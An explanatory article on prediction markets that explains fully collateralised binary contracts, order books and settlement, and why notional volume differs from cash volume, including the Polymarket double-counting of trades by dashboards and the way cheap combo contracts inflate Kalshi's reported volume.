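# Notional volume in prediction markets: what it measures, and what fully collateralised binary contracts reveal

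## What is a fully collateralised binary contract, and how is it traded?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, such as an election, a football match or an interest-rate decision. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The industry reports its size as notional volume, which counts every contract traded in a period as $1, whatever the buyer paid for it. Notional volume reached a monthly record of $123.6 billion in October 2026, according to a count by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture investor Andreessen Horowitz, reported in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). This figure does not show how much money was staked or how many people took part.

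### One trade

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether a bill will become law by 31 December. Ann thinks the bill has a good chance and buys 100 YES contracts at 30 cents each, paying $30. Ben doubts it and buys 100 NO contracts at 70 cents each, paying $70. The exchange's clearing house holds the $100 in escrow and makes the payout. If the bill becomes law by the deadline, Ann receives the $100, a gain of $70, and Ben loses his $70. If it doesn't, Ben receives the $100, a gain of $30, and Ann loses her $30. This example ignores the fees that exchanges charge.

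Each of these is a binary contract with two sides, YES and NO. It is fully collateralised because the two deposits make up the whole $1 payout when the contract is created. Under the definition in *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026), by the law firm Katten, each participant puts up the maximum possible loss at the time of the trade, and neither a broker nor the platform extends credit. Ann can lose only the $30 she has deposited, and Ben only his $70. Kalshi, the largest US exchange of this kind, therefore tells new customers that they can lose only money they have traded with and will never owe it money.

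The same condition applies to a market as a whole. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of prediction-market designs, require the money held to cover the worst case at all times. For a binary contract, let *Y* and *N* be the numbers of YES and NO contracts in existence. The market owes *Y* dollars if the event happens and *N* dollars if it does not, so its escrow *T* must satisfy

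*T* ≥ max(*Y*, *N*).

Contracts are always created in pairs of one YES and one NO, so *Y* equals *N* and $1 per pair is exactly enough collateral. Rahman and colleagues wrote the condition for blockchain markets, where each contract is a token that its owner can transfer. They note that exchanges such as Kalshi, which record positions in customers' accounts, often meet an equivalent condition at the account level.

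After Kalshi matches Ann with Ben, the clearing house becomes the counterparty to each of them. Ann then has a claim on the clearing house and none on Ben, whose name she never learns. Kalshi explains that if Ben could not pay, the clearing house would still have to complete the transaction. This should rarely happen, because the clearing house already holds both deposits.

There is more than one way to create a pair. Kalshi matches a YES order with a NO order when their prices add up to $1, and makes the pair from the two deposits, as with Ann and Ben. Polymarket, the other large venue, was built on code that also lets one trader create a pair alone. She deposits $1, receives one YES and one NO, and sells the side she does not want. If she sells the NO for 70 cents, she is left with a YES that cost her 30 cents, the same position as Ann's. In some older designs, the operator instead quoted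 prices by formula and put up a fund to cover its own possible losses, so the first trader did not have to wait for a second.

The companies that offer these contracts do not require full collateral on everything they sell. Katten reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, has approved at least one platform to offer prediction contracts on margin, where the trader deposits only a fraction of the exposure. Kalshi offers margin on perpetual futures, which track the price of an asset such as Bitcoin and never expire. It keeps the margin in a separate account from the customer's predictions balance.

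### The order book

Ann and Ben need not arrive at the same time, because an exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers waiting to be accepted. Suppose Ben arrives first and posts an offer to buy 100 NO at 70 cents. He is the maker, and Ann, who arrives later and accepts his offer, is the taker. According to Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?*, the maker declares a side, a price and a quantity, and takers match with the most generous offer available. When two offers have the same price, electronic order books normally fill the earlier one first. Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this rule price-time priority.

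Ann was able to buy YES from Ben's offer to buy NO because buying NO and selling YES are the same bet. Someone who sells a YES at 30 cents without owning one receives 30 cents now and owes $1 if the event happens, so he gains 30 cents if it doesn't happen and loses 70 cents if it does. Someone who buys a NO at 70 cents has the same possible gain and loss. Each also puts up 70 cents of his own money. The NO buyer pays it as the price, and the YES seller adds it to the 30 cents he received to fully collateralise the $1 he may owe.

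A bid for YES at price *X* is also an offer to sell NO at $1 − *X*. Kalshi therefore publishes only the bids on each side, and its guide for programmers, *Getting Orderbook Data*, shows how to derive the selling prices. If the best bid for YES is 28 cents and the best bid for NO is 70 cents, the cheapest YES on sale costs 100 − 70 = 30 cents. The bid–ask spread for YES is then 30 − 28 = 2 cents. The spread for NO is also 2 cents, because the cheapest NO on sale costs 100 − 28 = 72 cents and the best bid is 70 cents.

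A market maker, a trader who keeps offers standing on both sides, makes money from that gap. If other people accept both of her bids, she has bought a YES for 28 cents and a NO for 70. The pair is worth $1 whatever happens, so she makes 2 cents. She risks having only one bid accepted, by someone who knows something she does not. In the standard theory that Aldridge reviews, the spread compensates her for that risk.

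The spread also explains why the displayed prices of YES and NO may add up to slightly more or less than $1. Many sites display one price per side, either the last trade or the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Rahman and colleagues point out that such a mismatch is not an error. A risk-free profit exists only if someone can actually buy both sides for less than $1 in total, or sell both for more, and traders who look for such chances soon use them up.

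### Leaving early, and settlement

Ann can sell her contracts before December. Suppose a committee approves the bill in October and the price of YES rises to 55 cents. She can sell her 100 contracts to a new trader, Cara, for $55, a gain of $25. The $100 stays in escrow, and Cara takes over Ann's side of the contracts with Ben. This trade transfers existing contracts, whereas the first trade between Ann and Ben created them.

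If Ben also wants to get out, he and Ann can both exit without a newcomer. Ann sells her YES at 55 cents while Ben sells his NO at 45, and the exchange cancels the 100 pairs and returns the escrow, $55 to Ann and $45 to Ben. Ann has gained $25 and Ben has lost $25, before the vote on the bill. This trade is a redemption. (Polymarket's code calls creation, transfer and redemption "split", "swap" and "merge".) Open interest, the number of contracts in existence, was 100 after the creation. A transfer to Cara would have left it at 100, while the redemption reduces it to zero.

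Kalshi's *Prediction Markets 101* warns customers that they can exit a position early only if another user will take the other side, and that spreads widen as the outcome becomes more certain. A losing position therefore becomes harder to sell as the loss becomes more certain.

Contracts that nobody redeems early run until settlement, when someone rules on what happened. The ruling follows the contract's written terms, which can be narrower than the question on the screen. In an example from Kalshi, a contract on whether the president will say "immigrant" at a press conference might count "immigrants" and exclude "immigration". On Kalshi, a central decision-maker determines the outcome. On Polymarket, disputed outcomes go to UMA, an outside service that settles them by a vote recorded on a blockchain. Rahman and colleagues describe a Polymarket contract on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would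 wear a suit before July 2025, which traders contested after he appeared in a single-breasted jacket with patch chest pockets and matching trousers. After the ruling, each winning contract pays $1 and each losing one pays nothing. Kalshi credits the winners' accounts, while holders on Polymarket claim the money by handing in their tokens.

### Why 30 cents is read as 30 per cent

Suppose a trader believes that the event has probability *p*. Her expected profit is *p* − 0.30 dollars on a YES contract bought at 30 cents, and (1 − *p*) − 0.70 = 0.30 − *p* dollars on a NO contract bought at 70 cents. She therefore expects to profit from buying YES if she puts the chance above 30%, and from buying NO if she puts it below 30%. This is why people commonly read a YES price of 30 cents as a 30% chance.

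The sources take some care when describing prices as probabilities. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) says that a contract at 40 cents is "meant to represent" a 40% chance, and Katten adds that prices reflect traders' preferences as well as their beliefs. The arithmetic shows only the probability a trader must assign to an event to expect to break even. Checking whether events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time requires data on outcomes.

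### How an exchange differs from a sportsbook

Ann could make a bet with the same possible gain and loss at a sportsbook, by staking $30 at odds that return $100 if she wins. The sportsbook would take Ben's place and owe her the $70 if she won. Rahman and colleagues describe the bookmaker's side as "merely a promise to pay", because a bookmaker can quote odds without holding the funds for every possible payout. A prediction market holds the full payout from the first trade.

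Sportsbooks and exchanges also structure bets differently. A sportsbook takes a fixed stake and varies the payout with the odds, and the bet is a contract between the house and one named customer. An exchange fixes the payout at $1 and varies the price, so all YES contracts on the same event are interchangeable, and Ann can sell hers to Cara. Alex Kane, founder of the betting exchange Sporttrade, says in an InGame article that a sportsbook customer who wants to exit a bet early has only the house's own cash-out offer. On an exchange, according to the article, several market makers compete to quote the price.

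A sportsbook profits when its customers lose, whereas an exchange collects fees on trades and has no direct stake in who wins. On an exchange, one trader's gain is another's loss, so traders as a group lose the amount they pay in fees. Kalshi tells customers that they always trade against another member, never against the exchange. However, one of those members is Kalshi Trading, an affiliate that Kalshi describes as a separate company behind strict informational barriers.

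### From Iowa to the present venues

The modern form of these contracts began as an academic experiment in 1988, when the University of Iowa opened the Iowa Electronic Markets. These markets popularised the share that pays $1 if its outcome wins and nothing otherwise. Intrade, a commercial site, later popularised the now standard practice of giving every candidate in an election a separate YES–NO pair. Developers began proposing blockchain versions in 2014, and Polymarket, launched in 2020, became the most prominent. The 2024 US presidential election drew the general public to these markets in large numbers. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) put trading on that year's elections at $8.5 billion across the two venues. Trading then spread to sport. According to a16z crypto's *Charts*, a typical week's volume across all topics rose from around half a billion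 dollars in mid-2025 to between $6 billion and $7 billion in the spring of 2026, and an unusually eventful week in June 2026 set a record of $10.8 billion.

Three venues account for most of the trading and nearly all of the research. Since November 2020, Kalshi has held a CFTC licence as a designated contract market, the legal category for a US futures exchange. Customers can trade there directly or through brokers such as Robinhood.

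Polymarket International runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows each trade and the digital wallet that made it. Researchers can therefore follow individual wallets over time, though a wallet does not carry its owner's name and one person may use several. The CFTC does not regulate this venue, but Americans can reach it with software that disguises their location, according to Pew Research Center. In October 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) relayed a report that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into US users' access to Polymarket.

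Polymarket US is Polymarket's regulated American exchange. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) traces its history to January 2022, when the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million for running an unregistered market. In July 2025, Polymarket agreed to pay $112 million for QCEX, a small exchange and clearing house that already had CFTC licences. Polymarket US had $1.3 billion of volume in April 2026, compared with $9 billion on Polymarket International, but reached $14.8 billion in October.

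Many published figures are labelled only "Polymarket", so the reader has to find out which venue they cover. Pew Research Center uses the name for the international venue unless it specifies otherwise. Everything-PR's headline figures for October 2026 are $98 billion for Kalshi and $15 billion for Polymarket, but the Polymarket figure covers only the American exchange.

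## What does notional volume count, and why do published figures disagree?

Correct published volumes for the same venue and month can differ by a factor of two or three because some sources count contracts and others count dollars. Until December 2025, several widely used dashboards also mistakenly reported about twice Polymarket's actual cash volume.

### Two measures

Suppose a period contains several trades, and trade *i* involves *qᵢ* contracts at a price of *pᵢ* dollars each. Notional volume *N* adds up the contracts, and cash volume *C* adds up what they cost:

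*N* = Σ *qᵢ*  and  *C* = Σ *pᵢqᵢ*.

At $1 per contract, *N* is also an amount in dollars.

Dividing *C* by *N* gives the average price, weighted by the number of contracts in each trade, so *N*/*C* is 1 divided by that average. At an average price of 50 cents, notional volume is twice cash volume, and at 10 cents it is ten times cash volume. *N* always exceeds *C* because contracts trade below $1.

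a16z crypto also published a cash figure for the record month of October 2026, which Basis Desk gives as $22.7 billion, against $123.6 billion of notional volume. Notional volume was therefore 5.4 times cash volume, which implies an average price of about 18 cents per contract. Traders made 644 million trades that month, so the average trade involved about 192 contracts and $35. Notional volume was 58% higher than in September, while cash volume was only 25% higher, which implies that the average price fell from about 23 cents to about 18.

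Cash volume, unlike notional volume, depends on whose cash is counted. In Ann and Ben's original trade, each traded 100 contracts, but Ann paid $30 and Ben paid $70, so a cash figure is ambiguous without a note of whose cash it includes. If each trade is priced once from the YES side and once from the NO side, the two cash volumes add up to the notional volume, since *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

### Three trades in the same 100 contracts

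Suppose Ann and Ben create 100 pairs of contracts when YES costs 30 cents, with Ann taking YES and Ben taking NO. Ann later sells her YES contracts to Cara at 60 cents. When YES reaches 90 cents, Cara and Ben both want to exit, so the exchange redeems the pairs and cancels them.

| Trade | YES price | Notional volume | YES-side cash | Escrow afterwards | Open interest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
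| Creation (Ann and Ben) | 30¢ | $100 | $30 | $100 | 100 |
| Transfer (Ann to Cara) | 60¢ | $100 | $60 | $100 | 100 |
| Redemption (Cara and Ben) | 90¢ | $100 | $90 | $0 | 0 |
| Total | | $300 | $180 | | |

When the contracts are created, Ann puts $30 and Ben puts $70 into escrow. At the transfer, Cara pays Ann $60, and the escrow does not change. When the contracts are redeemed, the escrow pays $90 to Cara and $10 to Ben. Ann and Cara have each gained $30, and Ben has lost $60. Notional volume is $300, although the escrow never held more than $100 and no contracts remain.

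Open interest rises at the creation, stays level at the transfer and falls at the redemption, but notional volume goes up by the same amount each time. It therefore keeps growing while traders pass the same contracts around, and even while they close their positions.

The $1 count equals both traders' stakes added together in the creation but not in the transfer, although this equality is a common defence of the count. Cara bought a claim on $100 that was already in escrow, and her $60 replaced Ann's stake. Notional volume still rose by another $100, and by $100 again at the redemption, when money was leaving the market. Notional volume equals the money deposited only if every trade is a creation.

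The other columns do not show how much money the traders brought either. Ann brought $30, Ben $70 and Cara $60, for a total of $160. That is less than the cash volume of $180 and more than the $100 the escrow held at its peak. Calculating this total requires knowing who made each trade, which cannot be recovered from any sum over prices and quantities.

### How dashboards counted Polymarket's trades twice

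Anyone can compute Polymarket International's volume from its public blockchain records, but many people got it wrong. The error became widely known in December 2025 through *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, an analysis by Storm Slivkoff, a research partner at the investment firm Paradigm.

Polymarket matches orders on its own servers, then submits each match to the blockchain as a transaction with one taker and at least one maker. A program on the blockchain, the exchange contract, transfers the money and tokens and logs the trade. The log contains one OrderFilled record for each maker, plus one for the taker that covers the whole trade and lists the exchange contract as the counterparty. The exchange contract takes no position and puts up no money, so the taker's record describes the same trade a second time.

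Each record is accurate by itself, but most dashboards mistakenly added them all up. A simple sale of YES contracts for $4.13 appears once from the maker's side and once from the taker's, so the total comes to $8.26.

Paradigm also works through a more complicated transaction. A taker sold 10,000 YES contracts at 0.9 cents each, and the matching engine split the order between two makers. One maker bought 3,157.02 of the YES contracts, which is a transfer. The other was selling NO contracts, so the exchange paired 6,842.98 of those NO contracts with the taker's remaining YES contracts, cancelled the pairs and divided the escrow between the two sellers.

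| | Contracts | Taker's cash | Maker's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 3,157.02 | $28.41 | $28.41 |
| Redemption | 6,842.98 | $61.59 | $6,781.39 |
| Total | 10,000 | $90.00 | $6,809.80 |

Adding every OrderFilled record gives 20,000 contracts and $6,899.80, but the correct notional volume is 10,000 contracts. The cash volume has no single correct value, because the taker received $90 and the makers' side of the trade came to $6,809.80, about 76 times as much. Paradigm accepts the taker's cash, the maker's cash or the average of the two, because it says they give similar totals over days or months, and rejects only their sum. A popular website for browsing blockchain records showed this transaction as a bet of $28.41.

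There are eight possible kinds of match between one maker and one taker. The taker can buy YES, sell YES, buy NO or sell NO, and in each case the maker can either trade the same side or act on the opposite one. Four of the resulting matches are transfers, two are creations and two are redemptions. (Paradigm's printed list repeats one of the redemptions and leaves out a creation.)

Adding the dollar amounts on both sides of a trade counts the same money twice in a transfer, because the buyer's payment is the seller's receipt. It does not in a creation, where the maker and the taker each pay part of the $1 that goes into escrow. Paradigm objects to adding the two sides because other trading venues publish one-sided figures, which are not comparable with a two-sided figure for Polymarket.

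Polymarket replied that the error did not affect its own website. According to Protos' *Polymarket volume misreported as data providers double-count trades, report*, an account affiliated with the company said the site shows notional taker volume, as Kalshi's does. Rekt's *The Big Blind* also concludes that Polymarket's own numbers were always right. The error was in outside data providers' dashboards, and Paradigm reported that DefiLlama, Allium, Blockworks and others were correcting theirs.

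The corrections cut the published figures by almost half. According to Rekt, volume for November 2025 fell from the reported $3.7 billion to about $1.9 billion. Polymarket's lifetime total fell from roughly $25 billion to roughly $13.5 billion. Dan Smith, an analyst at Blockworks, had asked in August 2024 why dashboards were adding these records together, and data specialists had discussed the matter privately, but the public figures remained uncorrected for more than a year.

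Paradigm had a financial interest in the subject. A week earlier, it had led a $1 billion funding round for Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, at an $11 billion valuation, according to *Polymarket Team Member Accuses Kalshi of Inflating Esports Trading Volume*. Paradigm discloses the investment in its article. This interest is a reason to check the finding, which can be checked against the blockchain records.

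### What the public records show

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) collects the trade records of Polymarket's first-generation exchange from November 2022 to April 2026, when a new version replaced it. The 1.2 billion records add up to $60.9 billion. After Qin and Yang removed the records that list either of two addresses as the taker, $28.6 billion remained, or 46.9% of the raw total. They say the platform uses these addresses for routing. The addresses begin with the same characters as those of the two exchange contracts that Paradigm identifies, so the filter removes the redundant taker records.

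This confirms the double count, though removing it does not exactly halve the total. Qin and Yang kept the makers' cash, $28.6 billion, and removed the takers' cash, $32.3 billion. The gap was proportionally wider in 2024, when the makers' side was $3.91 billion and the takers' side was $4.89 billion, a quarter more. Paradigm's statement that the two sides give about the same total is therefore only roughly right, even over a whole year.

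Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) counted the takers' side in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*. They used data from Dune, a service for querying blockchain records, and found $28.41 billion of Polymarket volume between January 2024 and March 2026. This is close to Qin and Yang's $28.6 billion only by coincidence, because the two figures count opposite sides of each trade. The comparable figure is $32.3 billion, which also covers April 2026. The $3.9 billion difference is plausible for that month, since DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* puts Polymarket's April volume at $4.45 billion, including the American exchange.

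Researchers have since extended the cleaned records to the second-generation exchange. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports 1.14 billion trades worth $41.3 billion across both generations up to 15 August 2026. All of these totals are in cash, and the corresponding notional volumes would be considerably higher.

### Separating new contracts from old ones

Even a correct one-sided total mixes creations, transfers and redemptions. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, Tsang and Yang (2026) separate the three for the 2024 presidential election market.

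They start from the premise that the matching engine, not the trader, decides how to fill an order. In one transaction they describe, someone spent $100 on 238.1 YES contracts on Donald Trump at 42 cents. An existing holder sold 200 of them for $84. The exchange created the other 38.1 by matching the buyer with someone who paid $22.10 for NO contracts. The YES contracts from both sources were identical, so the buyer had no reason to care which were which.

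For one side of a market over some interval, let *T* be the cash paid in transfers, *M* the cash paid in creations and *B* the cash received in redemptions. Tsang and Yang define three measures:

- exchange-equivalent volume: *V* = *T* + min(*M*, *B*)
- net inflow: *F* = *M* − *B*
- gross activity: *G* = *T* + max(*M*, *B*) = *V* + |*F*|

The minimum in the formula for *V* pairs creations with redemptions. If one trader enters through a creation and another leaves through a redemption, the result is much the same as if the second had sold to the first. The pairing is an approximation because the two may have traded at different times and prices within the interval.

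In the three-trade example, the YES side has *T* = $60, *M* = $30 and *B* = $90. This gives *V* = $90, *F* = −$60 and *G* = $150. The NO side has *T* = $0, *M* = $70 and *B* = $10, so its net inflow is +$60. The two inflows cancel because the escrow was empty at the beginning and at the end. The $60 is Ben's loss, which went to Ann and Cara. No group of traders withdrew $60 of capital from YES while another group added $60 to NO. Tsang and Yang interpret positive net inflow on one side as fresh capital, but this is safe only when prices have not moved much between the creations and the redemptions.

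Tsang and Yang measured $391.0 million of exchange-equivalent volume and $176.4 million of net inflow in the Trump market for October 2024, the busiest month of that election. For the Harris market, they measured $191.9 million and $106.2 million. *The Anatomy of a Blockchain Prediction Market* (Tsang and Yang, 2026), a revised version of the paper, reports that simply summing the records for the Trump market gives $958 million.

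The simple sum counts the cash in each transfer twice and each of the two payments in a creation or redemption once. When creations exceed redemptions on both sides, the simple sum equals 2*V* + *F*, which is 2 × 391.0 + 176.4 = $958 million. Halving it, as a dashboard would to correct the double count, gives $479 million, which is higher than $391 million because it still includes half of the net inflow, *F*. The lower figure measures how much existing positions changed hands, while a one-sided total is the right figure for comparing Polymarket with other exchanges.

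### Conventions in use in 2026

The main sources of current figures have settled on one-sided counts, but they have not agreed on whether to multiply by price.

Pew Research Center publishes figures from The Block, a media and data company, and calls them "notional taker volume", the number of contracts that takers traded, with each counted at $1. Kalshi and Polymarket use the same convention on their own sites, according to Polymarket's reply to Paradigm. Dune's cross-venue comparison, in the form that Mancino and colleagues use, measures cash volume, the number of contracts multiplied by the price. DefiLlama's figures are also of the size one would expect from cash volume.

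The Block's total for April 2026, about $24 billion, covers Kalshi and Polymarket International. Subtracting $9 billion for Polymarket International leaves about $15 billion for Kalshi, and adding $1.3 billion for Polymarket US makes the coverage match DefiLlama's.

| April 2026 | The Block, contracts at $1 | DefiLlama | Ratio | Implied average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | about $15bn | $5.37bn | 2.8 | 36¢ |
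| Polymarket, both venues | $10.3bn | $4.45bn | 2.3 | 43¢ |
| Total | about $25bn | $9.82bn | 2.6 | 39¢ |

If both sources cover the same trades, the last column shows the average price on each platform. These prices are plausible, which supports the view that the gap comes from different definitions of volume and that neither source has missed or double-counted a large part of the market. They are still estimates because The Block's figures are rounded and the two sources may treat some trades differently.

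The choice of measure also affects how the companies compare. In April, Kalshi led Polymarket by about 46% in contracts and about 21% in cash. For January 2024 to March 2026, Mancino and colleagues, who count cash, put Polymarket ahead, with $28.41 billion to Kalshi's $24.41 billion.

By July the gap between the two sources had grown. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), a later Pew analysis of The Block's data, gives $53 billion for the two companies, while DefiLlama gives $18.07 billion. The ratio of 2.9 implies an average price of 34 cents. The October figures from a16z crypto imply an even lower average of 18 cents. Growing trade in very cheap contracts would lower the average in this way.

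Labels on published figures don't reliably show what the figures measure. DefiLlama calls some of its figures "notional volume", although their size is consistent with cash. Mancino and colleagues use "taker-notional" for price multiplied by quantity. Qin and Yang use "nominal volume" for the $60.9 billion, a cash sum that still includes the redundant records. Allium's *Polymarket Volume Data*, a guide by one of the data providers that had to correct its dashboard, defines volume as notional value and also calls it "the clearest single indicator of how much real money is moving". A notional figure alone cannot show how much money changes hands, because a 1-cent contract and a 99-cent contract add the same amount to it. The reliable way to tell whether a figure measures notional value or cash is to check whether its formula includes price.

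Published figures also disagree because they cover different venues. Everything-PR's October 2026 figures for Kalshi and Polymarket US, which come from the data site DeFi Rate, add up to $112.9 billion. If DeFi Rate and a16z crypto count volume in the same way, about $10.7 billion of a16z's $123.6 billion comes from Polymarket International and all other venues.

Brokers create a risk of double counting unrelated to blockchain records. Robinhood's customers place trades in its app, but an exchange executes them. Gouker reports $16.4 billion of volume at Robinhood in the third quarter of 2026 and about $142 billion at Kalshi. Adding these figures would count some trades twice. According to DefiLlama, since mid-June Robinhood had sent about 40% of its prediction-market volume to Rothera, an exchange it partly owns, and the other 60% to Kalshi. DefiLlama's industry totals exclude trading on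 Rothera, as well as event contracts on the futures exchange CME Group and on ForecastEx, an exchange owned by the broker Interactive Brokers.

### Growth since 2024

Pew's analyses of The Block's data provide the longest monthly series with a stated definition. All figures below are notional taker volume for Kalshi and Polymarket combined.

| Month | Volume |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | $0.8bn |
| October 2024 | $4.5bn |
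| November 2024 | $4.7bn |
| December 2024 | $3.5bn |
| February 2025 | $1.7bn |
| May 2025 | $1.9bn |
| September 2025 | under $5bn |
| April 2026 | about $24bn |
| May 2026 | $26bn |
| July 2026 | $53bn |

The figures for September 2025 and April 2026 come from Pew's earlier analysis, which leaves out Polymarket US. The other figures come from Pew's later analysis, which includes it. Polymarket US was still too small in April to change the trend.

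Volume rose fivefold in October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election, and by February 2025 it had fallen by almost two thirds from its November peak. Pew Research Center found that politics made up 90% of Kalshi's trading and 65% of Polymarket's in October and November 2024, when Kalshi did not yet offer sports contracts. Radde attributes the later doubling in volume, between May and July 2026, mostly to sport, a period that included the football World Cup (11 June to 19 July).

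A reader could easily halve the wrong figure for October 2024. According to Paradigm, a chart that shows about $2.5 billion for Polymarket in that month probably double-counts volume, and the correct cash volume is about half of that. The Block's figure of $4.5 billion is larger because it counts each contract at $1 and includes Kalshi, but it doesn't need halving because it counts each contract only once.

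Growth rates also depend on the measure, though less than the totals do. The Block's count rose more than tenfold between September 2025 and July 2026. DefiLlama's figures for the same two companies rose from $2.06 billion to $18.07 billion, a little under ninefold.

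## Why do cheap contracts inflate notional volume, and how does it compare with money wagered?

At a price of *p* dollars, $1 buys 1/*p* contracts and therefore adds 1/*p* dollars to notional volume.

| Price | Notional volume per $1 spent |
|---|---|
| 95¢ | $1.05 |
| 50¢ | $2 |
| 15¢ | $6.67 |
| 8¢ | $12.50 |
| 1¢ | $100 |
| 0.1¢ | $1,000 |

A small amount of money spent on very cheap contracts can account for most of the notional volume. If one person spends $10 at 50 cents and another spends $10 at 1 cent, notional volume is $1,020, and $1,000 of it comes from the second person.

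O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi Parlays Break Records, Make More Money Than Non-Sports Markets*, explains that a $1 bet at 1% odds counts as $100 of notional volume because the counterparty, usually an institutional market maker, has staked the other $99. A sportsbook that took the same bet would report only the customer's $1.

### How combos are built and priced

Most of the very cheap contracts are combos, which pay only if several events all happen. Bettors call a combo a parlay and each event a leg. Kalshi introduced combos in September 2025, and nearly all are on sport.

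A customer chooses the legs of a combo, and market makers receive a request for a quote. They respond through Kalshi's API, and the customer can accept or decline the price. If she accepts, she gets the YES side and the market maker gets the NO side. Most customers cannot take the NO side of a combo. O'Boyle notes that the process is so quick that few firms can compete on price.

These firms are nearly always professional. In *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026), the economist Eric Zitzewitz says that one group of institutions on prediction markets specialises in answering such requests and taking the other side. Kalshi doesn't publish their names.

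An extra leg can only lower the chance of winning, or at best leave it unchanged, because two events cannot both happen more often than one of them does. If the legs are independent and each has probability *q*, a combo of *n* legs has probability *qⁿ*. With legs that each have a 75% chance, the fair prices are:

| Legs | Fair price | Notional volume per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75¢ | $1.33 |
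| 6 | 17.8¢ | $5.62 |
| 11 | 4.2¢ | $24 |
| 20 | 0.3¢ | $315 |

Actual prices differ somewhat. Market makers add a margin, and legs from the same game are often related, so multiplying their probabilities does not give the true chance that all of them win.

Omar El Safy, who studies prediction markets for the newsletter *Predicted*, found this effect in Kalshi's trade data. Combos that span several games had an average price of about 9 cents, while those on a single basketball game were closer to 19 cents. Kalshi has also introduced templates with more legs, and customers tend to add legs within each template. The median price in a combo trade fell from about 15 cents at launch to 8 cents in May 2026. That drop increases the number of contracts $100 buys from 667 to 1,250, so notional volume nearly doubles for the same amount wagered.

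Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, counted 2.16 million different combos on Kalshi over the weekend of 12–13 September. The median combo had about six legs. About a quarter had at least 11, and these accounted for 47% of combo volume.

### Combos as a share of contracts and of cash

According to El Safy, combos accounted for $14.0 billion (16.6%) of Kalshi's $84.2 billion in notional volume between their launch and about the start of June 2026. Buyers paid $1.42 billion for them, so each dollar they paid added about $9.80 to notional volume. By the end of that period, combos made up more than a quarter of Kalshi's weekly volume. In the third quarter of 2026 they made up almost half, about $68 billion of $142 billion, according to Gouker.

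Combos spread even faster on Polymarket US. Breen, in *Polymarket US Combos Surge to More Than 20% of Trading Volume*, reports that they rose from 1.7% to 21.6% of the exchange's volume in one week in August, when the company opened them to all users of its app. Total volume barely changed that week.

The cash spent on Kalshi's combos is easier to measure than in other markets because customers buy only the YES side. O'Boyle gives figures for two busy days: 25 January, the day of the American football conference championships, and 11 July, which he covers in *Kalshi Has First $2 Billion Volume Day Saturday* (2026).

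| Combos on Kalshi | Notional volume | Buyers' cash | Notional per $1 of cash | Average price per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | $124.1m | $11.6m | $10.70 | 9.3¢ |
| Launch to about June 2026 | $14.0bn | $1.42bn | $9.80 | 10.2¢ |
| 11 July 2026 | over $800m | $58.7m | over $13.60 | under 7.3¢ |

In a later analysis that Breen summarises, El Safy found that $1 of cash produced about $11.70 of notional volume in combos and about $2.30 in the rest of Kalshi's markets. Contracts priced below 2 cents made up 62.3% of combo notional volume in August but cannot have supplied much of the money. At $11.70 of notional volume per dollar, the average combo contract cost about 8.5 cents. If 62.3% of the contracts cost at most 2 cents each, they contributed at most 1.25 of those 8.5 cents, or about 15% of the cash.

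Long-shot parlays on one Saturday in September are a more extreme case. According to *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026), they accounted for 38% of that day's record $3.01 billion of volume, on stakes of $4.1 million. Their notional volume was about $1.14 billion, or $279 for every dollar staked, at an average price of roughly a third of a cent.

El Safy recommends notional volume for comparing the market shares of Kalshi's products, and cash for judging their economics. But notional volume gives a fair comparison of market shares only when the products have similar prices. A dollar spent on combos adds about five times as much notional volume as a dollar spent elsewhere on Kalshi.

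The weekend of 12–13 September shows how much this matters. Kalshi's notional volume was $4.89 billion, of which Ramsey and Gouker attribute $2.97 billion to combos. Applying El Safy's August ratios gives a rough estimate of the cash:

| 12–13 September 2026 | Notional volume | Share of notional | Estimated cash | Share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combos | $2.97bn | 61% | $0.25bn | 23% |
| Everything else | $1.92bn | 39% | $0.83bn | 77% |
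| Total | $4.89bn | 100% | $1.09bn | 100% |

Combos make up 61% of notional volume but, on this estimate, roughly a quarter of the cash. On another day, 5 September, notional volume was $1.344 billion for combos and $949 million for other contracts. The same ratios give a total of $527 million in cash for that day, close to the $540 million measured for takers, as Dorson reports in *Kalshi Has Best Volume Day* (2026).

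That comparison checks only the total, but data from May also allow a check on the split between combos and other contracts. In *Kalshi's True Betting Handle Obscured* (2026), O'Boyle puts combos at around 26% of Kalshi's notional volume and says that takers spent $13.9 million on them "over the last seven days". The $13.9 million must be a daily average, like the other seven-day figures in the article, because El Safy's total for May is $463 million, or $14.9 million a day. At $13.9 million a week, the month's total would be only about $62 million. Takers spent $208.8 million a day on all contracts, so combos accounted for about 7% of the cash, compared with 26% of notional volume. Each dollar spent on combos therefore produced about 4.9 times as much notional volume as a dollar spent on other contracts. The August ratios give 5.1.

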